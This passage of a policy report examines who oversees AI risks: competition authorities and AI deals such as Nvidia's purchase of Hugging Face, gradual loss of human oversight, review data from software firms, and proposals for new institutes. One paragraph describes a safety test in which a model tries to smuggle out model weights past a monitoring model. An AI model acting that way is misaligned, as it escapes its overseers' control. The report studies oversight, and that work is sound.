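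- A company's donations and its access to ministers leave the index unchanged.

### What competition authorities can do about AI

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can demand documents, block mergers and punish abuse of a dominant position. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, it can also give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then set rules for its conduct. In October 2025 it gave Google this status in general search. The decision covers the AI-generated answers in Google's search results but not the Gemini assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review. Kirkwood reported that the CMA had recommended that officials consider investigating computing power under the Act but had taken no formal action by December 2025.

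The CMA has looked at several AI partnerships under merger law and found that most fell outside it. In March 2025, for example, it decided it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had considerable influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. An investor can therefore gain substantial power without triggering a merger review.

Ministers have also pressed the CMA to support growth. In January 2025 they replaced its chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, and in May they issued a "strategic steer" that put growth and investment first. The steer is not binding, and the CMA decides cases independently. Its decision on Google five months later suggests it still acts against large companies. But a steer can also affect which cases officials open, and outsiders seldom learn about cases that officials decide not to open.

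In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the investors had gained rights to a share of revenue and some say in the developers' business, while the developers had to spend much of the investment on the investors' cloud services. They warned that this could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers. The study did not require any remedy.

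American rules on disclosing deals are also unsettled. A court struck down a 2025 form that required merging companies to give the authorities more information. The FTC has paused its appeal until the end of 2026, and the agencies have asked whether to change the exemptions for minority stakes and investments, according to National Law Review's *Competition Currents* (2026). Changing those exemptions could matter a great deal for AI, because many AI partnerships involve minority stakes.

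The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that other businesses rely on to reach customers. It lists the services it covers, including search engines, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants, but not chips or generative AI as such. The DMA therefore applies to AI mainly when a gatekeeper builds it into a listed service. In January 2026, for example, the Commission opened proceedings on how Google should give rival AI services access to Android features that Gemini uses. In November 2025 it had begun examining whether the Act should cover Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. A separate chatbot might also be covered if the Commission classified it as a virtual assistant or a search engine.

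The AI Economics Institute, the British government's research unit on AI and the economy, can study concentration without waiting for a merger. It plans to examine how AI affects firms' entry and exit and how profits are divided between them. It also intends to study Britain's dependence on computing power, energy, talent and global supply chains, which could reveal that the country relies too heavily on one supplier. But the institute describes itself as "not a policy-setting body", so the Competition and Markets Authority or a minister would have to act on its findings.

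### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models, according to Nvidia's announcement. Many are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia has more than half of the market for the graphics chips that run AI data centres, according to *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (The Indian Express, 2026).

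Nvidia could use Hugging Face to protect its chip business without banning anyone from the site. It might make models on the site run best on its own chips, so that developers who download one have a reason to buy Nvidia hardware. Rival chipmakers use Hugging Face to test and optimise their products, and may be less willing to do so once a competitor owns it.

Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will support models, clouds and chips from every company, and that nobody will need Nvidia's hardware to use it. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicted that this promise would become the central issue in the competition reviews. A regulator could easily check for an outright ban on rival chips, but would have more trouble proving that engineers had given rivals slower or later support.

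The US Justice Department has asked about the deal, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report based on two unnamed people. Officials wanted to know whether Nvidia would control a "fundamental distribution point for AI" and how it might use Hugging Face to harm rivals. They are also asking about Nvidia's wider conduct, including whether it offered more AI chips to customers who bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from the start-up Groq.

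The Justice Department has not announced any result, and its inquiries may lead to no action. President Trump has disclosed that he owns Nvidia shares, and he and Huang have often appeared together. NDTV reports no indication that Trump is involved in the investigation, but the department answers to him, and he would gain if Nvidia's share price rose.

European regulators may take an interest in the deal because half of Hugging Face's employees are in Paris, as Euronews' *Could Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty* (2026) noted. France's competition authority is already investigating Nvidia's conduct. *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the authority raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023 and had almost completed its case by July 2026. That case began long before the Hugging Face deal and is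 not a review of it.

Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*, published after Huang's resignation in November, mentions only the American inquiry. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so the European Commission and the CMA still have time to open reviews. Companies also often talk to regulators privately before a formal review starts.

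The Commission might need a national authority's help to take the case. EU merger law relies mainly on turnover, and Hugging Face may sell too little in Europe to qualify despite the price of the deal. The same problem arose in 2024 when Nvidia bought Run:ai, a start-up whose software helps AI chips run more efficiently. Italy used a power to "call in" deals below the normal thresholds and referred the purchase to the Commission, which approved it without conditions. The campaign group ARTICLE 19 said in *European Commission* that the purchase would reinforce Nvidia's dominance in advanced chips.

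Nvidia challenged the referral in court even though it had won approval, as Weil's *Catch me if you can* explains. According to EUR-Lex's summary of its application, Nvidia argues that Italy's call-in powers are "loosely defined" and that the Commission had no right to accept the case. MLex reported that nine EU countries had such powers by June 2026 and another twelve were due to get them. If Nvidia wins, the Commission could lose its best way to examine purchases of small but important AI companies.

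The Booking judgment could help the Commission if it takes the case. The court accepted that Booking could use its position in flights, where it was not dominant, to strengthen its dominance in hotels, according to Mondaq's *EU General Court Upholds First-Ever “Ecosystem” Merger Prohibition*. Officials could argue that Nvidia would use Hugging Face in the same way to protect its dominance in chips. But the court tied its reasoning closely to the hotel market, and Booking may appeal. Developers can also publish models on other websites, so Nvidia would risk losing users if it treated rival chips badly.

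### Whether other public bodies watch political power

Competition law doesn't prohibit political influence as such, so responsibility for it would have to lie elsewhere, and electoral regulators come closest to having it. The US Federal Election Commission (FEC) and Britain's Electoral Commission publish campaign donations, which lets voters see some of the AI industry's political spending. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include AI investors and OpenAI's president, has raised more than $100 million for American elections. The FEC decided in 2024 not to write special rules for AI in campaign adverts. Neither regulator is responsible for testing whether a popular chatbot favours a candidate, although AISI has planned research on subtle political influence.

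Lobbying disclosure rules have large gaps. In the United States, companies report what they spend on lobbying, but individuals generally have to register only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for a client. A chief executive who occasionally calls the president would not normally have to register. Britain's statutory register covers consultants who lobby for clients but not companies' own staff. Government departments publish records of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, but usually describe the subject in only a few words.

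Procurement officials have a better view of the state's dependence on a supplier. American guidance from April 2025 tells agencies to avoid getting locked in to one AI vendor. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their chatbots for $1 for the first year. Such offers let agencies compare products cheaply, but they also make lock-in harder to avoid, because an agency whose staff build their work around one product will find it expensive to leave. Officials also make these decisions contract by contract, so several departments can each choose sensibly and together leave the government dependent on one company.

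Constitutional bodies could address the danger of a coup. The House of Lords Constitution Committee can investigate broad constitutional questions, though it can only make recommendations. Courts can stop unlawful uses of power, but usually only after someone brings a case. Neither has a defined responsibility for AI-based political power. The law also requires soldiers to refuse plainly unlawful orders, but no equivalent duty applies to the software that might replace them.

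### Whether rivalry and open models are enough

Some people think competition already limits the concentration of power, and the market for models provides good evidence for this. Open-source developers are closing the gap with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports* (Nolan, 2026). A business that can download a good model has an alternative if a supplier raises its prices. Nvidia has serious challengers too. Google and Broadcom design AI chips together, and Advanced Micro Devices has signed billion-dollar deals with several AI laboratories.

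Open models still leave a bottleneck in the supply of the chips they run on, and may even move power from model developers to chipmakers. Nvidia is the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, and is now buying the site. Companies can also cut off one another's access. After SpaceX bought the company behind the coding tool Cursor, OpenAI decided to withdraw its models from the tool from November 2026, The Indian Express reported. Cursor's customers could switch to other models, but a small business had little say in the decision.

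Rivalry does less to limit political influence, because competitors often want the same thing from government. In July 2026 Huang publicised a letter from 25 companies, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir, that urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models unduly. The companies may be right about the policy, but their opinions are not independent, because they share an interest in the outcome.

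Open models offer some protection against a monopoly on capability because they give governments, journalists and researchers their own tools. The protection is weaker if a company's best unreleased system is far ahead of anything the public can download. Outsiders can measure the gap between released models, but they cannot reliably measure how far ahead unreleased models are.

Competition can also conflict with safety. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported in September 2026 that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible AI safety collaboration between companies before deciding whether it was a problem. An agreement to delay dangerous models could protect the public but also shield the largest companies from newcomers. A competition authority can judge the effect on the market, but would need technical advice to judge how dangerous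 the models are.

### The five questions for each kind of power

| Question | Market power | Influence over government | Command of the most capable systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remit | Yes, competition authorities | Partly; electoral, lobbying and procurement bodies each cover a piece | Partly; testing institutes study the models, not who controls them |
| Data | Yes, with legal powers to demand it | Donations, some lobbying and contracts, but few private conversations | Mostly voluntary in Britain and the United States; legal powers in the EU |
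| Staff and money | Yes, though cases take years | Only for existing duties | For testing, not for studying control |
| Duty to report | On many formal decisions, but not on AI concentration in general | Registers and accounts, but no overall assessment | No duty to report publicly on who commands the models |
| Power to act | Yes | Mainly to enforce disclosure and procurement rules | The AI Office can restrict models on the EU market |

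Market power is the only one of the three risks that is clearly someone's responsibility. It falls to competition authorities, which can compel companies to answer questions and can block deals. These powers are stronger than any AIEI has over job losses. The authorities' main weaknesses are slow cases, political pressure and merger rules that don't always cover partnerships and small companies.

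Many bodies each have partial responsibility for monitoring influence over government. To assess how much influence Nvidia has in Washington, a single body would have to combine evidence on its lobbying, its contracts, its executives' access to officials and the government's need for its chips. That body would have to be independent of political leaders, who may benefit from their relationship with the company.

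Oversight is weakest on the question of who controls the most capable systems. The AI Office comes closest to providing it, because it has legal powers over models on the EU market, but companies can decide that concentration of power isn't a risk of their model. AISI has the technical skill to look for hidden loyalties in models but no legal right to enter a company and find out who could have put them there.

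## Gradual loss of human oversight

People can lose power over decisions without anyone seizing it, for instance when officials get used to approving whatever software drafts for them. Laws and official guidance in Britain, the EU and the United States call for human involvement in many such decisions, but as far as the public record shows, no public body measures how much of the decision-making people still do overall.

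### How it differs from loss of control

The AI Security Institute (AISI) studies loss of control by taking an ability that could let a model escape its operators, breaking it into smaller abilities and building a test for each. In one test, a model tries to smuggle out a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) while completing a legitimate task, and a second model monitors it for the theft. The result describes one model, and if that model gets past the monitor, the developer can retrain it or improve the monitor.

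*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies dangers from AI, describes gradual loss of human oversight as an unintended process that involves many AI systems and has no single defining event. Much of the work of managing it would therefore have to happen after AI systems are released, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs.

A more reliable model might speed up this loss, because people hand more decisions to a system they trust.

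### The argument for gradual disempowerment

The best-known account of where this could lead is *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues (2025). Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate choice, as when they vote or decide what to buy. They also do it without trying, because institutions need their work and cooperation. A firm has to keep its staff from leaving, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
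3. If AI can do this work better or more cheaply, institutions will need people less. Competition makes it costly for any one firm or country to hold back.
4. People then lose the influence that came from being needed, and their deliberate choices also carry less weight.
5. Because the economy, the state and culture affect one another, a decline in one makes it harder for the others to correct it. The loss could eventually become permanent.

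British public finances illustrate the second and third steps. Because much of the government's revenue comes from taxes on wages, a chancellor has a strong reason to care whether people have jobs. If most revenue came from a few very profitable AI companies instead, the chancellor might worry more about those companies leaving the country. Some oil-rich states show a mild version of this, since a government with oil income can tax its citizens lightly and may give them less say in how they are governed. Political scientists dispute how strong that link is.

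The fifth step matters most for oversight. Voters who lose their jobs would normally press the government for help, and officials would work out what to do. But if AI systems also advise those officials and write most of what voters read, and the companies selling those systems pay most of the taxes, each of the usual ways to correct the problem would depend partly on the systems that caused it. Kulveit and his co-authors conclude that making each AI system follow its designer's intentions would not be enough, and they say nobody has a plausible plan to stop the process.

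### Objections and replies

Tom Davidson, one of the researchers who argued that AI could make a coup easier, criticises the theory in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He argues that people would still own companies, land and other capital after their labour had lost its value. AI systems could invest on their behalf, and governments could tax anything the systems earned for themselves. He expects wealth to become very concentrated, but still held by humans.

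Defenders of the theory reply that ownership depends on a state that enforces it, and that formal ownership isn't the same as control. For example, Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend it. This example helps them less than it seems to, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which were not gradual or unnoticed.

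Davidson also doubts that leaders would let their power slip away if their AI advisers were honest and competent, because the advisers would warn them. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* answered a similar point in the discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*. He argued that even if everyone had a perfectly faithful AI representative, the representatives might fail to solve problems that require cooperation. In an arms race, for example, AI diplomats might get better at making binding threats as well as at negotiating. He was not certain, and said it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together.

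Handing decisions to AI is also not necessarily bad. Davidson points out that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that a well-designed AI could serve them better than they serve themselves. This is persuasive for many individual decisions, but someone still has to keep checking that the AI deserves that trust, which becomes harder as fewer people understand the work.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that Kulveit and his co-authors describe only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the conflict and organised resistance that usually accompany major changes. People who fear AI may strike, protest or vote for restrictions long before it can replace them. California's law on AI-related layoffs is a small example. The prospect of such resistance makes a smooth loss of human power less likely, but people can organise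 more easily over jobs than over something few of them can see, such as the number of seconds an official spends on each file.

Davidson's most practical objection is that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, so society can deal with it once it becomes clearer. This is reasonable if someone is watching closely enough to notice the problem. People can support measuring the early stages without accepting the most extreme conclusion of *Gradual Disempowerment*.

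### How oversight fails at one desk

Suppose a council officer reviews decisions that an AI system has prepared on housing applications. If she has 500 decisions to approve in an eight-hour day without breaks, she can spend 57.6 seconds on each. If the council then uses the system for ten times as many applications and hires nobody else, she has less than six seconds for each, although the council can still truthfully say that a person approves every decision.

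If a proper check takes five minutes, one officer can do 96 in an eight-hour day. The council would need five or six officers to check 500 decisions a day, and more than 50 to check 5,000. Few organisations that buy software to save labour would hire 50 people to check it.

She could instead check 96 randomly chosen decisions properly each day and let the rest through. If the system gets 2% of its decisions wrong, a day's 5,000 decisions contain about 100 errors, and she would find about two of them, which helps very few applicants. But after 20 working days she would have checked 1,920 decisions and could estimate the error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. The council could use that estimate to judge whether the system works, which it could not do from six-second approvals.

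Human review can become a formality even without advanced AI. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had used software to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The software was a fairly simple matching program. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine claims.

More time would not entirely solve the problem, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over other evidence. In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, students using it missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that automation bias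 affects experts as well as novices, and that simple training or instructions don't prevent it.

These findings led the legal scholar Ben Green to argue in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. Having a reviewer can then make a faulty system look acceptable and shift the blame for its errors to junior staff.

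### What happened when a company doubled its output

Software development offers unusually good evidence on reviewing, because programmers' tools record who wrote each change and who approved it. Programmers submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of completed changes per engineer within a year. Among the 564 developers with enough data, the monthly average rose from 21.2 changes in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

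The total number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an automated tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages don't show that people at the company were doing more careful reviewing than before, even though they oversaw a much smaller share of what it produced. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026, so the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

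Software quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that developers later had to undo fell slightly, and they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures could miss security flaws or code that becomes hard to maintain. The company is also only one case, and an unusual one because it gave its staff unlimited use of AI tools. If quality did hold up, the automated reviews may have been good enough, and the company has so far lost little by giving up some human oversight.

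Evidence from open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect, is more mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers closed most AI-assisted changes without explicit review. Among these changes, contributors who did not own the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. The reverse was true for changes written without AI.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI, and this rate barely moved over the period. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. But this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people were responsible for many of the unreviewed changes. For contributors the study calls "fleet operators",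 the rate fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use.

Even a recorded human review may depend on AI. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers reported using AI to understand changes or guide their reviews, and 25% used it to decide which parts of a change deserved attention. This can help a busy reviewer, but if the AI that summarises a change misses the same flaw as the AI that wrote it, the reviewer may never look at the faulty lines.

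All this evidence comes from programming, which has good records and automated tests. The same percentages may not apply to benefits offices or hospitals. Those organisations could still face the same shortage of reviewers, and they have fewer ways to find errors afterwards.

### What AISI's study of agent tools could observe

AISI has come closest to measuring how much AI systems do by themselves across many organisations. For *How are AI agents used?*, its researcher Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026. An agent needs such tools to do anything outside a conversation. Stein sorted them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something, for example by editing a file or sending money.

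Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over the 16 months. General-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a web browser, rose from 41% to 50%. Software development accounted for 90% of downloads. Tools for high-stakes work were much rarer outside finance, and usually dealt with the less sensitive parts of that work. Medical tools, for instance, could process images but not authorise prescriptions.

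The study shows what agents could do more clearly than what they did. Download counts don't show whether or how often anyone used a tool, and Stein had them for only about a fifth of the collections in which developers publish their tools. He also explains that an agent's autonomy depends on how its user configures it. The data would look the same for two companies that downloaded the same payment tool, even if one required a manager to approve every transfer and the other let the agent pay anyone without approval.

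For payments, Stein also sorted the tools by the level of autonomy they seemed designed for. The number of published tool collections that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. These data help regulators anticipate developments, but they don't show how many payments went through without a person's approval. The study describes the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical so far.

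The method may also become less useful. Someone who downloads a payment tool probably wants an agent to make payments, but an agent with a browser could do almost anything. If agents start building their own tools as they need them, many tools will never appear in a public collection.

Stein developed the monitor in collaboration with the Bank of England, and suggests that future work should measure agents' actions as a share of all financial transactions. That would actually measure how much people still do. It would need data from banks and payment companies rather than from websites where developers share code.

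### What the laws and guidance require

#### The European Union

Article 14 of the AI Act contains the most detailed legal duty on human oversight. Companies that build high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring or decisions on benefits, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias. A separate provision requires organisations that use these systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

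Lawmakers have postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Once the duties apply, national authorities will check individual systems and the organisations that use them. So an authority could find that a recruitment system has a working override button without learning that recruiters across the country hardly ever press it. The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models are separate and don't fill this gap.

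EU data protection law gives people some protection against decisions made solely by a machine. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended this protection in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The judgment makes it harder for a company to avoid the rules by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends, but it helps mainly when someone complains or a regulator investigates.

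#### Britain

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the British version of these rules. Organisations may now make most significant decisions entirely by machine, as long as they tell the people affected, let them contest the decision, and let them ask for a person to intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it, and a review by the officer with six seconds per file might not qualify. The data protection regulator would have to examine the organisation to determine whether it did.

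For many decisions, British law therefore doesn't require a person to be involved from the start. Anyone who asks can have a person involved afterwards, but many people may not ask if they don't understand the decision or don't have time to challenge it.

Britain also has a public record of government algorithms. Under government policy, though not by law, central departments must publish an entry for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts with the public directly. The template covers how often staff use the tool and what part people play in the decision, which is some of the information a national count would need. It doesn't cover how long staff spend on each case or how often they overrule the tool. The record has also been far from complete. The Commons Public Accounts Committee complained in March 2025 that departments had published only 33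 entries by that January.

#### The United States

Guidance issued by the White House budget office in April 2025 covers federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Agencies must test and monitor these systems, train the staff who run them, ensure human oversight and offer a way to appeal. A senior official in each agency can waive a requirement but must report the waiver. The guidance doesn't bind private companies.

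Agencies also publish yearly inventories of how they use AI. These come closer to an overall picture, but they count uses rather than decisions, so a system that processes ten million claims takes up one line, the same as a system that helps one office sort its post.

#### Financial regulators

Financial regulators mostly supervise individual firms. In Britain, named senior managers are accountable for their part of a bank's business, including the AI it uses. Regulators also occasionally examine the sector as a whole. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, firms said that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous.

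The survey comes closer to counting human involvement than anything published by the other regulators discussed here. Its main weakness is that firms rated themselves. The 2% also refers to uses rather than decisions, so if those few systems approve millions of card payments, they could make most of the decisions in the survey.

Under EU securities law, an investment firm that reports a trade to its regulator has to identify the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision. Regulators can therefore work out how much trading people still decide on, at least formally. The rule predates today's AI and is meant to prevent market abuse rather than to track human oversight. Still, it shows that an organisation can record who or what made each decision as it is made, even for millions of decisions a day.

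#### National auditors

Auditors can examine any department and compare it with others, which makes them well suited to this problem. So far they have mainly counted systems:

- Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies for a 2024 report and found that 37% had deployed AI.
- The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that the number of AI uses at 11 agencies had nearly doubled in a year, from 571 to 1,110.
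- The Netherlands Court of Audit found 433 AI systems in central government in 2024, of which only 5% appeared in the public register of algorithms.

The Dutch result also shows that an auditor can reveal gaps in other bodies' records. But these reports are occasional, and none of them measured how many decisions people still made.

### Whether anybody counts the total

The table shows how far each set of rules or bodies looks beyond a single case.

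| Rules or body | One system | One organisation | The total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 and related duties | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Partly, through duties on users | No |
| British data protection law | Yes | Yes, if the regulator investigates | No |
| British record of government algorithms | Yes | No | No, though entries give some data on scale |
| US federal guidance | Yes | Yes, through agency inventories | Number of uses only |
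| Financial regulators | Sometimes | Yes | Partly, through surveys and trading records |
| National auditors | Sometimes | Yes | Number of systems only |

Britain now allows machines to make many decisions alone, the American guidance covers only federal agencies, and the EU's main duty hasn't started. Critics therefore overstate these rules when they say, as they sometimes do, that every process must include a human. They are nearly right that nobody counts how much decision-making people still do overall. Regulators have partial figures for finance, and auditors have counted systems, but none of these bodies has published an estimate for a whole government, let alone a whole economy.

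Gradual loss of human oversight has no owner under the five questions for owning a risk. Several bodies cover part of it, and some can demand data from the organisations they supervise, but none is required to report on the overall trend. AISI has the technical skill to study the trend and an interest in how well human reviewers perform, but it can't require a ministry or a bank to hand over its decision records.

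This gap matters because every organisation could comply with the rules while human oversight declined overall. Suppose an agency made 1,000 decisions last year, all by people working without AI. This year it makes 5,000, of which people make 900 without AI, and AI prepares the other 4,100 for an official to approve in a few seconds each. The agency can report human involvement in every decision in both years, even though the share that people worked out themselves has fallen from 100% to 18%.

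### What a count would need to measure

A count would first have to define a decision. A spam filter makes billions of choices that hardly matter, while a court may decide on bail a few hundred times a month. Adding these together would produce a meaningless number, so statisticians would need separate figures for different kinds of decision, such as benefits, hiring, credit, medical treatment and policing. For each kind, they would need to know:

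- how many decisions organisations make
- how many of these a person makes alone, a person makes with AI advice, AI prepares for approval, and AI makes by itself
- how much time and information the reviewer has, and whether the reviewer also relies on AI to understand the case
- how often reviewers change the result
- how often they catch errors that testers have planted
- whether the organisation can reverse a decision, and whether it could carry on without the system

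Several of these figures would be misleading alone. If officials overrule a system in only 1% of cases, the system may be excellent or the officials may have stopped reading its output. Planting errors can show which is true, because attentive officials would catch most of them. The count would need to include both absolute numbers and shares, since the two moved in opposite directions at the company that He and colleagues studied.

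Some of the data would be easy to collect. Case-management software usually records when an official opens a file and when she approves it, so an organisation could calculate the median review time. It would be harder to tell who is acting on the open internet, where an agent that controls a browser can look just like a person. Some researchers have proposed giving agents identifiers for this reason.

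Targets could make measurements of human oversight less reliable. If a ministry had to show that its officials spent at least two minutes on each file, some of them would leave files open without reading them. Surprise checks with planted errors would be harder to cheat, although testers would have to remove the errors before they affected a real applicant.

A fall in the share of benefits or bail decisions made by people would be a clear warning if reviews also became shorter and caught fewer planted errors. A falling share alone would not prove a problem, since people may be glad to let software approve a simple parking permit in a second. Measurement would have to start while people still make many of the decisions on benefits and bail, because otherwise nobody could tell how much had changed.

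## Proposals for who should watch these risks

People disagree about who should monitor AI's structural effects, a job that would include tracking who really makes decisions. Some would keep the testing institutes out of this work, while others would widen their remits. The government could also set up specialist institutes, create a single central body, or rely on the agencies that already regulate each sector. Most of the public debate has taken place in Britain and concerns AI regulation in general, so participants often have privacy or discrimination in mind.

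### Keeping the testing institutes narrow

Few people know how to break the safeguards of a frontier model, and AI companies compete to hire them. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) was the only government body outside the United States with access to it. The Indian Express reported that AISI released its findings six days after the announcement. An institute that also had to study AI's effects on wages and education might have taken longer.

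AISI also depends on developers' goodwill. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that AISI published a letter in September 2026 saying Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. By October AISI was testing the latest models again, but the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Developers give testers access to unreleased models partly so that they can fix the flaws testers find. They might be less willing to do so if the same institute could announce that a model will put clerks out of work.

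*Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, from the Tony Blair Institute, recommends that AISI become an independent technical body that advances the science of testing, promotes international standards and supports outside assessments of safety. The think tank's main worry is that AISI might become a regulator. That worry applies less to social research, because a team can study overreliance on AI without the power to punish anyone.

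A narrow remit also hasn't protected AISI's access to models. The Trump administration blocked foreign testers in 2026, more than a year after British ministers had focused AISI on security. A law could make AISI less dependent on goodwill, and the British government once promised it a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Even with such a law, Britain would struggle to make an American company hand over a model that the US government had told it to withhold.

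The best argument for a narrow remit is that the institutes' tests measure models, while structural effects appear in workplaces and public services. But anyone who accepts this still has to name someone else to monitor those effects, as ministers did for jobs when they created the AI Economics Institute (AIEI).

### Widening the testing institutes

Testers often see what a model can do before employers do. Suppose AISI finds in March that an unreleased model can do most of a trainee caseworker's tasks. The developer starts selling it in June, employers cut their autumn intake, and the drop in hiring appears in payroll data the following January. AISI would have had ten months' warning. It already employs social scientists who study persuasion, attachment and overreliance, so it would have some expertise to build on.

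But capability alone doesn't show which workers employers will stop hiring. AISI would need payroll records to find out, and AIEI is better placed to get them.

Security work could also crowd out social research. A manager with one spare researcher will usually assign her to study an AI agent that has just broken into a company, not solicitors' gradual loss of skill. Ministers may reinforce this habit. When Baroness Lloyd described AISI's research to the House of Lords in October 2025, she listed cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Her list omitted societal resilience and human influence, although both were in AISI's published agenda. A separate budget for social research would offer some protection.

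Secrecy is harder to deal with. AISI keeps some of its research confidential. That makes sense for instructions on making anthrax, but the public needs to see evidence about employment and about how officials check decisions.

### Creating specialist institutes

Researchers need different evidence for each structural effect. Payroll records can show a fall in junior hiring. To study dependence, researchers need to test how well people work without AI, and to measure oversight, they need logs of how long officials keep files open. A study of concentrated power would draw on contracts, ownership records and lists of ministers' meetings. Specialists who use one of these kinds of evidence every day would probably study the effect better than a small team in a security institute.

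The AI Economics Institute (AIEI) shows that Britain can set up such a body within months. Three more institutes with AIEI's budget of about £10 million a year would together cost about £30 million a year, half of what the government allotted to AISI annually before the October 2026 increase. AIEI also plans to leave work to universities and companies where they can do it just as well, which should help keep costs down.

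However, a position inside government like AIEI's would suit some subjects badly. An institute on concentrated power would have to examine ministers' own dealings with AI companies. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan from Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, illustrates the difficulty. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic but intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest.

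An institute on power would be safer under Parliament. The National Audit Office already has this arrangement, since its head is an officer of the House of Commons and ministers cannot tell it what to examine. An institute on dependence would face the objection that the state should not monitor beliefs, but it could avoid much of that objection by testing only skills.

Separate institutes could also miss that different effects have the same cause. A law firm that stops recruiting trainees reduces employment now and leaves fewer people able to check AI's work in ten years. A labour institute might record the first effect and a skills institute the second without either noticing the connection.

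Small institutes are also vulnerable to reorganisation. Within seven weeks of AIEI's opening, the government announced it would abolish the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), one of AIEI's two parent departments. AIEI survived and later got more money, but neither is guaranteed for a body with no legal basis.

### Creating a single regulator

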